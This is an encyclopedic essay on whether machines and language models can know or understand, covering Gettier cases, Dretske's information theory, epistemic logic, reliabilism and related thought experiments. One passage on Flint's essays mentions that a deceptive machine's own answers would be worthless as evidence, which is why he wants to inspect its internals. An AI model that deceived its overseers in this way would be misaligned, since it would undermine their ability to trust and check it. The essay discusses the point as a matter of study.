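# Whether machines know or understand: functional accounts and the objection that they empty the words

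## What it means to say that a machine knows or understands

People who build and use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often say things like "the model knows that Paris is in France". Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and the philosophy of mind both ask whether such a sentence can be literally true. Some philosophers say it can, because knowing consists in having inner states that do certain things, and a machine's states could do them too. Their critics reply that this definition makes knowledge so easy to have that the word stops meaning anything.

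The sentence about Paris has at least four readings. On the weakest, some state inside the machine carries the information, so an engineer with the right instrument could read the fact from that state, as a traveller could read it from an atlas.

On a second reading, a model knows that Paris is in France if it nearly always answers "France" when asked where Paris is, whether the wording is plain or odd. Much research on language models has used a more lenient version. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defining Knowledge* that, under a common test, a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the blank in just one wording, such as "The capital of Germany is __". They point out that the same model may answer "Berlin" there but "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

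Someone who says that a machine knows something may mean that one of its states plays the role that knowledge plays in a person. A person who knows that Paris is in France also concludes that the Louvre is in France, packs euros for a visit, and objects when someone says that Paris is in Belgium. A system that could only recite "Paris is in France" would not know this in that sense, however reliably it recited the sentence.

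Finally, the speaker may mean that someone is aware of the fact, but "aware" has more than one sense. Rapaport (2014), in *As technology develops, do you think it will ever make sense*, imagines a computer that stores both a proposition and a record that the proposition is in its database, and he finds it plausible to call such a computer "aware" of what it knows. People who doubt that a machine is aware of anything usually have conscious experience in mind, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Storing a record about its own database does not obviously give a computer this kind of experience.

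### Facts, skills and understanding

The Paris sentence reports propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is so. A person can know how to swim, by contrast, without being able to state a single truth about buoyancy. Such know-how is perhaps the easiest kind of knowledge to grant a machine, since a chess program that beats grandmasters can evidently play chess. But Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in their 2024 letter *LLMs don't know anything*, deny language models even this know-how, arguing that the models do not really do anything because people do things with them.

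To understand a subject is to grasp how its parts depend on one another, which takes more than knowing facts about it. A pupil may know the date of every battle in a war and have no idea why either side lost. Understanding also comes in degrees. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, makes the metaphor of "grasping" more definite by citing the philosopher James Woodward's idea that someone who understands a system can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, a pupil who understands the war can say something sensible about how it would have gone if the harbour had not frozen.

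### Truth, belief and justification

Philosophers have focused mostly on propositional knowledge. On the traditional analysis, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a subject knows a proposition exactly when the proposition is true, the subject believes it, and the belief is justified.

The truth condition is needed because nobody can know what is false. Without the belief condition, a person would know things that had never crossed her mind. The third condition, justification, is meant to exclude guesses, but it does not exclude enough. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes a man called Smith who has applied for the same job as a man called Jones. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten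 coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he does not realise that he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it, because he is right by luck.

Philosophers have proposed many repairs since. There is no consensus that any of them works, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, and some epistemologists doubt that knowledge has an analysis at all. Critics therefore cannot reject a definition of machine knowledge merely for departing from the accepted definition of knowledge, because there isn't one. But to meet Gettier's objection, the definition must still distinguish a true answer that amounts to knowledge from one that is true by accident, and a program can easily be right by accident.

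When S is a machine, the truth condition poses no difficulty, since Paris is in France no matter who or what says so. The justification condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the belief must have the property of being justified, but the subject need not have gone through any activity of justifying it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*. Rapaport suggests that if a computer deduces a proposition from stored axioms, the deduction would be justification enough. For a language model, Fierro and colleagues list other candidates, including tracing an answer back to training documents and having the model cite sources, but they leave open which of these is good enough.

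Belief is the condition for knowledge that is difficult to apply to a machine. Fierro and colleagues offer a weak definition, on which a model believes a proposition when it gives it high confidence compared with rival answers, and a strong one, on which it must also believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. The strong definition is too demanding, because no human believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Under it, nobody would know that Paris is in France. On the most lenient definition they consider, a model knows whatever it outputs, which removes the difference between knowing something and asserting it. Their survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists found that the two professions prefer different definitions, which partly explains why they misunderstand each other.

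Lipton and Sprevak (2006) agree in *Are machines able to have knowledge?* that a machine must be able to represent how the world might be before it can believe anything. Philosophers call this property intentionality, which means being about something, as a belief about Paris is about Paris, and has no special connection to intending. A state that is about something can also be wrong about it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat this possibility of error as what distinguishes a representation from a mere effect. For example, a puddle is an effect of rain, but unlike a forecaster, it cannot be mistaken about the weather.

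### What makes an account functional

On a functional account, a system knows or understands because of what its states do, whatever they are made of and whether or not they feel like anything. Similarly, something that moves liquid is a pump whether it is made of steel or muscle. "Knower" is the same sort of word on this account, so the difference between a computer's silicon and a person's neurons matters only if the silicon fails to perform the required functions.

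Philosophers who define knowledge by the job it does disagree about what that job is. It might be carrying information, reliably producing true answers, or standing in the right pattern of causes and effects, called a causal role. Some hold instead that a system has knowledge when crediting it with knowledge is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour. Louise Antony proposes a causal-role requirement. She argues that information is information *for the machine* only if the states that store it are richly integrated with the machine's other states, above all with its inputs and outputs. She adds that the inputs must also stand in the proper relation to the things in the world that the information concerns, so inner organisation alone is not enough.

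The first three readings of the Paris sentence are functional in this sense. Whether the reading on which someone is aware of the fact is also functional depends on what awareness is. Rapaport's second database entry is clearly functional, but those who insist on conscious experience hold that a description of functions leaves it out.

### How a language model arrives at "France"

Millière and Buckner describe how a language model works. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of calculation. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token's numbers with a weighted blend of the numbers for other tokens, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the numbers for "it" come to reflect its link with "class". The model then computes how likely each token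 in its vocabulary is to come next. After "Paris is in", a good model gives "France" a high probability. The model appends a likely token and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. An enormous set of numerical weights determines the results. During training, an algorithm adjusts these weights little by little so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text, often trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on sample exchanges and on answers that people have ranked, but programmers don't need to enter Paris in a list of French cities at any stage.

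Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a program knows nothing because it only predicts tokens. Later training optimises for more than prediction, and in any case the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people also use them to solve crosswords. Rejecting this argument does not show that machines know anything.

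### Evidence for understanding and understanding itself

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far a dropped object falls in a given number of seconds. The program LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements and returns the matching entry. The program EQUATION computes

d = ½ × g × t²,

where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared) and t the time, so that two seconds gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air friction and the measurements do not. On a certain test LOOK-UP therefore gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent.

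Two imagined scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, disagree about which of two programs, LOOK-UP or EQUATION, has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, holding that understanding consists at least partly in doing well on the test. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because he thinks a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, which lies in the program's internal structure and how it captures the dependence of distance on time. They agree about every score and about how both programs work, so running the test again would not settle their disagreement about what understanding is.

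Evidence that a machine understands is different from what its understanding consists in, just as a fever is different from an infection. A fever is a reason to suspect an infection, but a patient can have either without the other. Arguments about language models go wrong when people overlook this difference. Millière and Buckner warn that test scores can mislead in both directions. A model may succeed because the test questions were in its training text, or fail because of some feature of the task unrelated to the ability being tested. The warning makes immediate sense if scores are evidence of something further. Someone who thinks understanding is just good performance has to put the point differently, probably as a demand for more questions and more unusual ones.

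### Three ways for a definition to be empty

Critics who say that functional accounts empty the words "know" and "understand" of meaning may be making any of three complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

The over-inclusion objection is that a definition counts so many things as knowers that calling something a knower is uninformative. If knowing a fact were just being in a state that varies with it, a wet pavement would know that it had rained. Mark Sprevak, in his exchange with Peter Lipton, noticed a related danger in stretching the word "machine" to cover every possible system, since it then becomes trivially true that machines can understand.

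The change-of-subject objection is that a redefined word no longer answers the question people were asking. A definition can exclude many things and still face this objection. If "knower" meant anything with a serial number, rocks and pavements would be excluded and anyone could check whether something qualified, but the definition would be worthless because nobody who wondered whether machines know things was asking about serial numbers. The objection is especially strong for a word as widely used as "know". It is one of the ten most common verbs in English, as Hannon notes in *Knowledge, Concept of*, and linguists have claimed that every human language has an equivalent, so if a specialist gives it a new sense, most listeners will still understand it in the old one. A similar dispute has already begun over the term "instrumental knowledge". Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures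 to world models*, credit language models with it, and Goddu and colleagues object that the term already refers to what people and animals learn by seeing what their own actions bring about.

Another objection is that the claim is untestable. If a defender of machine understanding treats every success as proof and blames every failure on the wording of the question, no result can count against her view. Each excuse may be reasonable on its own, which makes the habit hard to notice. Sceptics can make the same mistake by dismissing each new success as mimicry without saying what would count as more than mimicry. Those who tie understanding to conscious experience also have trouble testing their claims, since, as Chen and colleagues observe, there is no widely accepted way to measure experience.

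### A rock, a thermostat, a look-up table and a language model

A definition of knowledge is easiest to judge when one applies it to the same few objects each time. Four will serve.

A rock on a hillside warms in the sun and cools at night, so its temperature varies with the weather, but nothing in the rock uses that variation.

The thermostat is famous in philosophy because John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, was willing to credit it with beliefs and John Searle thought that absurd. A metal strip inside the thermostat bends as the room cools, closing a circuit that turns on the heating, and straightens as the room warms, turning the heating off. A candle burning underneath keeps the strip warm, so the heating stays off even in a cold room.

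A look-up table stores an answer to each question and does no computation beyond finding it. It can be as small as LOOK-UP or as large as the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds an intelligent conversation by finding the matching entry in a database of every possible exchange. Nobody could build Block's machine, but it is useful to philosophers because it would give perfect answers without working any of them out.

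The actual dispute is about language models. Like the look-up table, they store some passages of their training text word for word. But, as Millière and Buckner report, they also produce text that appears nowhere in that training material, and their capacity to memorise is limited.

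## Knowing as carrying information

On the weakest reading of the sentence about Paris, a machine knows that Paris is in France if one of its states carries that information. Nobody doubts that machines carry information, and engineers have been able to measure it since Claude Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948. Shannon wanted to send messages accurately down a line, and for that purpose it did not matter what the messages meant or whether they were true. His theory measures the amount of information in bits, but a theory of knowledge also needs a rule for when a state carries the information *that* the room is cold, or *that* Paris is in France.

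### Dretske's definition

The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed such a rule in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, while P(s is F, given k alone) is less than 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Someone knows that s is F if the information that s is F causes her belief that s is F, or keeps that belief in place. Take a driver who looks at her fuel gauge. If the needle can point to half only when the tank is half full, the needle carries the information that the tank is half full. If that information is what makes her believe it, she knows it.

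Dretske thought that carrying information required a probability of exactly 1, though that seems a lot to ask. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A dashboard could then carry the information that the tank is half full and the information that the oil is warm, but not the information that both are so, because the probability of both might be only 0.81. Dretske also wanted information to survive copying, as a text survives on a photocopy of a photocopy, and under a 0.9 standard it might not. If each of seven clerks copies a report faithfully nine times in ten, the chance that all seven do so is below a half, although each clerk meets the standard.

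The strict standard does let Dretske explain, without an extra clause about luck, why Smith does not know in Gettier's case of the ten coins. The company president's assurance did not settle who would be hired, so Smith's evidence left open how many coins the successful man had. It therefore did not carry the information that the man had ten. Smith's belief was true, but no such information caused it.

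One objection is that almost nothing has a probability of 1, since a gauge's needle can stick. Dretske replied that some conditions belong to the channel that carries the information, and that a receiver can take them for granted unless there is a real possibility that they will fail. A driver whose gauge has always worked can learn from the needle without first checking the wiring. Dretske conceded that which possibilities count as real depends partly on practical concerns. A nurse watching a premature baby's incubator might reasonably worry about faults that a gardener watching a greenhouse would ignore.

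Dretske did not think that simple instruments have beliefs. A thermostat's metal strip bends according to its own temperature, and the bend carries information about the room only because the strip's temperature does. Nothing in the device makes the bend about the room rather than the strip. On his account, then, a thermostat may carry the information that the room is cold without knowing that it is.

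### The same idea in computer science

Computer scientists arrived at a similar definition, but without requiring belief. In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein, working on what he called situated automata, wanted to say what a robot knew without supposing that it stored sentences. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi gave the definition its standard textbook treatment in *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995).

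This account describes a system by listing all its possible histories. A point is a moment in one of those histories. At each point, every component has a local state, which is whatever is going on inside it. A component knows p at a point if p holds at every possible point where the component has that same local state.

The definition is useful to network designers. If messages can get lost, a computer that has just sent one is in the same local state whether or not it arrived, so it does not know that it arrived. Receiving an acknowledgement puts the sender in a state it could not be in unless the message had arrived, so it then knows. But the computer that sent the acknowledgement does not yet know that the acknowledgement got through. An engineer can use this reasoning to prove that a set of rules for exchanging messages will work, and the proof does not depend on whether the computers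 are aware of anything.

### Working through the thermostat

Suppose that a thermostat's sensor cannot fail, and ignore the short delay while the strip bends. Then there are only two kinds of possible point: the room is cold and the heating is on, or the room is warm and the heating is off. The room is cold at every point where the thermostat is on, so the thermostat in its "on" state knows that the room is cold.

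If the strip can stick in its bent position, the heating can stay on in a warm room. The thermostat is then on at some points where the room is warm, so in its "on" state it no longer knows that the room is cold. In its "off" state it still knows that the room is warm, because a strip stuck in the bent position never turns the heating off. If a candle can also warm the strip, the heating can be off in a cold room, so the thermostat loses that knowledge too.

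These changes do not affect an actual, working thermostat. The room is cold, the strip has bent because of the cold, and the heating has come on. Only the list of possible points has changed, and somebody has to draw up that list. If an engineer includes every imaginable fault, no device knows anything about its surroundings, and a person could not know anything by sight either.

Shannon's measure is more forgiving. Suppose that cold and warm are equally likely and that the thermostat is in the wrong state one time in ten, whichever the room is. Before anyone looks at the thermostat, the uncertainty about the room is 1 bit. Afterwards it is

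−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the thermostat's state carries about 0.53 bits about whether the room is cold. Yet on Dretske's test it carries no information that the room is cold, because the probability of cold, given that the heating is on, is only 0.9. He could hardly treat a fault that occurs one time in ten as something to hold fixed. An error rate of one in a thousand would raise the figure to about 0.99 bits, and the thermostat would still fail his test.

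The number of bits also doesn't measure whether a state is right. A badly wired thermostat that is wrong nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits too, because an observer who knew about the wiring could reverse its readings. That is a sensible measure of how much an observer could learn from the device, but it would be odd to say that a thermostat knows the temperature when it heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones unheated. People who count a state as knowledge if it is right often enough, even if it is fallible, usually adopt reliabilism, the view that knowledge comes from a process that mostly yields truths.

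### What the rock knows

A rock that has only one local state is in that state at every possible point, so by the definition in *Reasoning about Knowledge* it knows exactly what holds at every point. It does not know whether it is raining, but it knows that it is either raining or not, along with every other truth of logic, including theorems that no mathematician has proved.

The thermostat knows even more if the list of points is short. When the engineer rules out sensor faults, "the sensor works" holds at every point, so both the thermostat and the rock on the hillside know that the thermostat's sensor works. Dretske avoids this result by requiring that a fact's probability be less than 1 before the signal arrives, so no signal can carry information about what the receiver already takes for granted. But a theorem's probability is always 1, so no signal can carry the information that it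 is true, and his definition leaves mathematical knowledge unexplained.

Philosophers and computer scientists call the rock's condition logical omniscience. Any component, however complicated, that knows some things in this sense also knows everything that follows from them. Someone who knows the rules of chess would thereby know whether White can force a win. Fagin and his colleagues were aware of this. They intended the definition to help an outside analyst describe a system, and did not suppose that the component could work out or report what it knew.

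One remedy they discuss is to say that a component knows p only if it has an algorithm that, when run on its local state, returns "yes" to the question whether p. A rock has no such algorithm, so it knows nothing, and a chess player knows only what she can work out. This repair is sensible, but it abandons the original idea. A state now has to carry the information that p in a form the system can use, and what counts as using it depends on the system's other parts.

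One could also credit the hillside rock with two local states, warm and cool. If only the sun ever warmed it, the rock would know when it was warm that the sun had been shining, by the same reasoning that credits the thermostat with knowledge of the room. Both definitions of carrying information treat the rock and the thermostat alike here. The obvious difference is that the thermostat does something with its state.

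### Flint's search for a better definition

Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, tried to find out what must be added to information to make knowledge. In his series of online essays, *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), he asks what it would mean, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in some region of a closed system. In a discussion under the opening essay, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), he explains that he would like to be able to examine a robot vacuum cleaner's internals and find out whether it has acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, since a deceptive machine's own answers would be worthless as evidence. He therefore does not assume that the system contains agents or computers. He considers and rejects four definitions.

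He begins with the idea that knowledge resembles what it is about. If the drawings aboard an old sailing ship look more and more like the nearby coast, knowledge seems to be accumulating on the ship. But a chart can also be stored in a computer's memory, where the electrical charges need not look anything like a coastline.

Mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much the state of one thing reveals about another, avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the chart is encoded. Imagine a computer with a camera that searches a shipping container for an object and records where it is. If someone repeated the search many times with the object in different places, the computer's memory would vary with the object's position, whatever code the computer used. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's metal case and disturbs electrons there, so the case gains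 information about the object too. Flint also gives the example of a rock orbiting the Earth. On his view, the rock gathers an enormous amount of information about human affairs from the light that the planet reflects onto it, but knows nothing about them.

One reader, duck_master, accepted the conclusion. He replied that the rock could be said to have the knowledge, since with enough patience one could learn about human affairs by examining it. When another reader asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, duck_master answered that knowledge of a particular fact can be absent even if no object lacks knowledge altogether. He also admitted that he had not known what 384,384 × 20,201 was until he used a calculator, although the answer followed from arithmetic he already knew. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, because what he learned from the calculator cannot be explained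 as information about the world.

Flint may also be overstating how much we can learn from the rock. Its electrons respond to cosmic rays, heat and much else, and an observer who cannot separate these effects may learn almost nothing about human affairs from them, just as an encrypted letter is useless without the key. Moving a few atoms would also spoil the rock's record, but it would not spoil a chart.

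Flint's next definition partly captures this sturdiness. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's physical states so that someone who knows the present group can predict the next without knowing the finer details. The "high" and "low" states of a computer's memory cells are an example. Each covers a vast number of electron arrangements, but the program runs the same way for all of them. If only information in such a layer counts as knowledge, the computer's memory still knows where the object is, but its metal case does not.

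A computer that merely records everything its camera captures is a problem for this account, because it holds more information than a person who forgets most of what she saw but has worked out how things behave. Flint would be mildly concerned to find that his vacuum cleaner had stored some videos of people, and much more concerned if it had derived a model of human psychology from them. Yet deriving a model from recordings adds no information about the people in them. A theorem of Shannon's theory is that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source, and in practice processing usually loses some.

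The view that knowing is carrying information faces a serious difficulty when applied to language models. An algorithm computes a model's weights from its training material, so whatever training adds, it isn't further information about the world in Shannon's sense. If how much a thing knows depended only on how much information it carries about the world, a disk holding all of that material would know at least as much as the model, even if nobody ever read it.

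Flint's last proposal is to identify knowledge by its effect on action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) he compares go-karts approaching a right-hand bend. A sophisticated kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the bend and plans its turn. A simple kart drives straight on until it hits a wall, corrects its course a little and carries on. He then imagines freezing the world just as each kart enters the bend and swapping the right turn for a left one. The sophisticated kart does worse than if it had approached a left turn from the start, because it has already committed to turning right. The simple kart bumps along the wall just as it would have anyway. Flint takes the loss of performance as a measure of what a kart had learned about its surroundings. A simple kart that also records everything on a hard drive shows no such loss, so the test excludes the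 recorder that was a counterexample to his previous definition.

Flint's counterexample is a ship that sinks after its crew have drawn an accurate map of a coast but before anyone has used it. On this definition, no knowledge accumulated aboard, because nobody acted on the map. Flint finds that hard to accept, and would not want to overlook a machine's model of its owners merely because the machine had not yet acted on it.

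The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the crew could have steered by their map if the storm had spared them, just as a match that nobody strikes is still flammable. In a comment on the essay, johnswentworth suggests building this into the definition by asking which choices information makes possible, rather than what someone does with it. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. If someone hands him a paper marked with a different symbol for each kind, he can treat them differently, whether or not he ever does. This restates the local-state definition in terms of action, since the smith must do the same thing in any two situations where he is in the same state. But it requires somebody who is able to act, because the map supports choices only for people who can read it. Flint had hoped to recognise knowledge from the physics of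 a region alone, without first deciding whether there were any agents in it.

### Room for error

None of the definitions so far allows a thermostat to be mistaken about the room. If the strip can stick, the "on" state no longer carries the information that the room is cold. It still carries the information that either the room is cold or the strip is stuck, which is true whenever the heating is on. Any other possible fault can be added as a further alternative, so the information the state carries is always true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It matters because a state that cannot be wrong does not yet represent anything, and beliefs require representation.

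In his 1981 book, Dretske tried to solve the problem by appealing to learning. While a child learns the word "robin", say, her teachers show her only robins, in good light, and an inner state comes to carry the information that a robin is present. Once the lessons are over, other birds sometimes trigger the same state, and then she is wrong. Jerry Fodor objected that the end of the lessons is not a sharp boundary. More seriously, another small bird with a red breast would have triggered the state if one had flown past during the lessons. So even during the lessons, the state carried only the information that a robin *or something very like one* was there.

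Dretske and Ruth Millikan both developed a more promising answer, that content depends on what a state is for. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a state can likewise have the function of indicating cold even when it fails to. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske held that an inner state acquires such a function when learning gives it control over some movement because of what the state indicates. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan looked instead to the history of the systems that use a signal. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Most slaps may be false alarms, but they still mean danger because beavers inherited the habit of diving from ancestors who survived real danger by diving.

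This excludes the rock, because its warmth has no function. The thermostat's "on" state has the function of indicating cold because engineers designed it to, so when the strip sticks, the thermostat misrepresents the room's temperature. On this kind of theory, then, the state can be true or false. Dretske would not have counted it as a belief. If one does, the thermostat meets his definition of knowledge whenever the information that the room is cold causes that state.

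However, history does not always settle what a state indicates. A frog snaps at small dark specks, and frogs that did so left more descendants because the specks were usually flies. The state in the frog's eye could mean "fly", "small dark speck" or "food". The three nearly always went together in the frog's past, so its history of selection does not easily show which is right. The same problem arises for language models. Training preserved certain weights because they helped to predict text, and some of that text was about Paris. One could say that the resulting states have the function of tracking Paris, or only of tracking which words follow "Paris". When people later rank the model's answers and prefer true ones, they give some support to the first description, although they may also reward answers that merely sound true.

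In 1987 Donald Davidson proposed a well-known test for theories of this sort. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy talks and behaves as he would, but it has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing. On Millikan's theory none of its states means anything, and she accepts this consequence. The equivalent for machines would be a disk whose random noise happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. It would give the same answers as the original, but on a historical theory it would know nothing. This is awkward for someone drawn to functional accounts by the idea that what matters is what a system's states do, because on Millikan's theory what they do now is not enough.

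### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, reject historical theories for a similar reason. They wanted a definition that would cover a synthetic organism or a sample from an alien planet, and historical theories apply only to things with the right kind of past. They define semantic information, meaning information significant to the system itself, as the information about its environment that the system needs to keep existing.

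To measure what information is worth to a system, one imagines breaking the link between the system and its surroundings. If many rocks were moved to randomly chosen fields, about as many would crumble within a year as if they had been left alone, so a rock's information about its field is worth almost nothing to the rock. A hurricane is more active, fed by heat from the sea, but it too would be much the same an hour after being moved over another warm ocean. A bird that has hidden food for the winter, however, is more likely to die if it is moved to an unfamiliar forest, because its memories of the hiding places are useless there.

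Kolchinsky and Wolpert make "go on existing" precise with a measure they call viability. They mainly define it as low entropy, meaning the system is likely to be in one of a small number of states. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a bacterium whose atoms could be in any arrangement is almost certainly dead. The value of a system's information is the system's viability at some later time minus the viability it would have had if someone had scrambled the information at the start.

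Scrambling everything at once does not show which information mattered, so the method is to scramble as much as possible without lowering viability and count what is left. In the simplest example, a creature has one bit about which of two places contains food and a thousand bits about things that make no difference to it, so only one of its 1,001 bits is meaningful.

They also simulated a creature that starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one contains food. Each place is equally likely, so the creature has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. But it can eat immediately if the food is in the middle or next to it, so it gains nothing from distinguishing those three places. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. These possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives about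 1.37 bits, so roughly 60 per cent of the creature's information is meaningful.

The measure can also be applied to error, because information can have a negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count this as misrepresenting the world. But the measure tracks whether an organism is worse off, which is different from whether it is wrong. The mutant may sense the direction of the food perfectly and respond badly. A false belief can also help an animal to survive, as when a nervous rabbit takes every rustle for a fox.

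The measure gives the rock a score close to zero. The thermostat also scores close to zero, because it will last just as long on the wall if its readings have nothing to do with the room. But the result depends on where one draws the boundary. If the system is the whole house, scrambling the thermostat's readings in winter could damage it by letting the pipes freeze. The result also depends on the timescale. A language model's weights will survive on their disk for the next hour whether or not they match the world, but over several years a company would probably delete a model that got everything wrong. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist applying the measure has to choose the boundary, the period and the definition of viability. They suggest that one might make the first two choices less arbitrary by looking for the boundary and period that give the highest values. They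 also think it may be possible in principle to derive the definition of viability from how the system and its surroundings behave over time.

The measure is too strict to define knowledge, though it is not offered as a definition. A historian who has memorised the dates of minor medieval battles would live as long without them, so by this measure they are meaningless to her. But she knows them. She can recall them, correct someone who gets one wrong, and use them to work out which king was on the throne.

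## Knowing as reliably getting things right

Unlike Dretske's test, reliabilism requires only a process that mostly yields truths, so an occasional error does not rule out knowledge. This fits the second reading of the sentence about Paris, in which a model has to answer correctly nearly every time.

### Good thermometers and good processes

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong wanted to explain knowledge that doesn't rest on reasoning. Someone who steps outside and feels that it is cold, for example, hasn't inferred this from anything. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he compared such beliefs to thermometer readings. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives a true reading if the room happens to be at 20 degrees, but a good thermometer is built so that, given the laws of nature, it reads 20 only when the room is at 20. On Armstrong's account, a true belief that rests on no reasoning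 is knowledge when it is related to the fact as a good thermometer's reading is related to the temperature.

On the reliability account, a woman who believes that there is a robin on the lawn knows it if she is right and has some property H, such as having good eyesight and standing in daylight. It must be a law that anyone with H who believes something of that kind is right. The law doesn't require her to notice every robin. She might miss one in the hedge and still know about the one on the lawn, just as a thermometer that registers nothing below zero can work well in a kitchen.

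Armstrong compared thermometer readings with beliefs only in how each is tied to the facts. A thermometer has no beliefs, so he did not conclude that it knows the temperature.

Alvin Goldman applied a similar idea to justification in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to false beliefs, while sight and memory mostly lead to true ones. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He set no exact success rate and did not require perfection. Because good reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion, he required only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly leads to true conclusions when its premises are true.

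That clause is useful for judging a look-up table. Finding the right entry is an extremely reliable process if the entries are true, so whether the table's answers are reliably produced depends on how the entries got there. They are if a careful experimenter measured falling objects and typed in the results. The same answers would be true only by luck if a clerk had typed in random numbers that all happened to be correct. Goldman called his theory historical because it covers how a belief came about as well as the believer's present state.

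Reliability alone does not meet Gettier's objection. Smith trusted a company president, counted some coins and drew a valid conclusion, which are all good ways of forming beliefs. Goldman had already suggested in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) that to know something, a person must also be able to tell the actual situation from relevant alternatives. His example is Henry, who drives through a district where people have put up papier-mâché barn fronts that look real from the road. Henry happens to look at the only real barn and correctly thinks "that's a barn", but he would have thought the same in front of a fake. A program that answers "Paris" whenever someone asks for the capital of a European country is in a similar position when the country is France.

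### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Laurence BonJour objected that a process can be reliable even if the believer has no reason to trust it. In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), he imagines a man, Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the idea that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to believe this, because as far as Norman can tell it is just a hunch.

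Goldman's 1979 theory already offered a partial defence, since it denies that a belief is justified if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led him to give it up. This deals with Samantha, another of BonJour's clairvoyants, who ignores a mass of news reports placing the President in Washington. But Norman has no such reports. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman answered that Norman should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed signs of it by now. This is a fair point about a grown man who has been clairvoyant for years, but it has less force if he gained the power that morning, and BonJour's objection would work equally well in that case.

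Keith Lehrer's example in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990) is closer to the case of a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature around him very accurately and causes him to have correct thoughts about it. Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and it is. He has never checked such a thought against a thermometer and doesn't wonder where it came from. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but does not know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea that the information is correct.

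Not everybody shares that verdict. In a 2008 experiment, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found that people were more willing to say that Truetemp knows after reading about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing after reading about someone who clearly had it. A verdict that shifts with the previous case is weak evidence for either side. But Lehrer's argument does not depend entirely on people's first reactions, since he also argues that Truetemp cannot tell his good thoughts about the temperature from idle ones.

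Most people who rely on a language model are better placed than Truetemp because they can check a sample of its answers and learn which questions it handles well. That gives them reason to believe the next answer, as a laboratory's records give a nurse reason to trust its blood tests. Whether the model itself has such a reason is a separate question, since a company could publish excellent test results without changing anything inside the model.

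### The parrot that says "red"

Truetemp at least understands the thought that it is 104 degrees, but another line of criticism starts with a reliable response that involves no understanding. Wilfrid Sellars held in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that to call a state knowledge is to place it among reasons, where the speaker can justify what she says. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, imagines a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Unlike a child who makes the same report, the parrot cannot conclude that the thing is coloured or deny that it is green. Brandom concludes that the parrot has not claimed anything, and neither has a thermometer that reads "40 degrees". He adds that if responding reliably were enough, a lump of iron would classify its surroundings as wet whenever it rusted.

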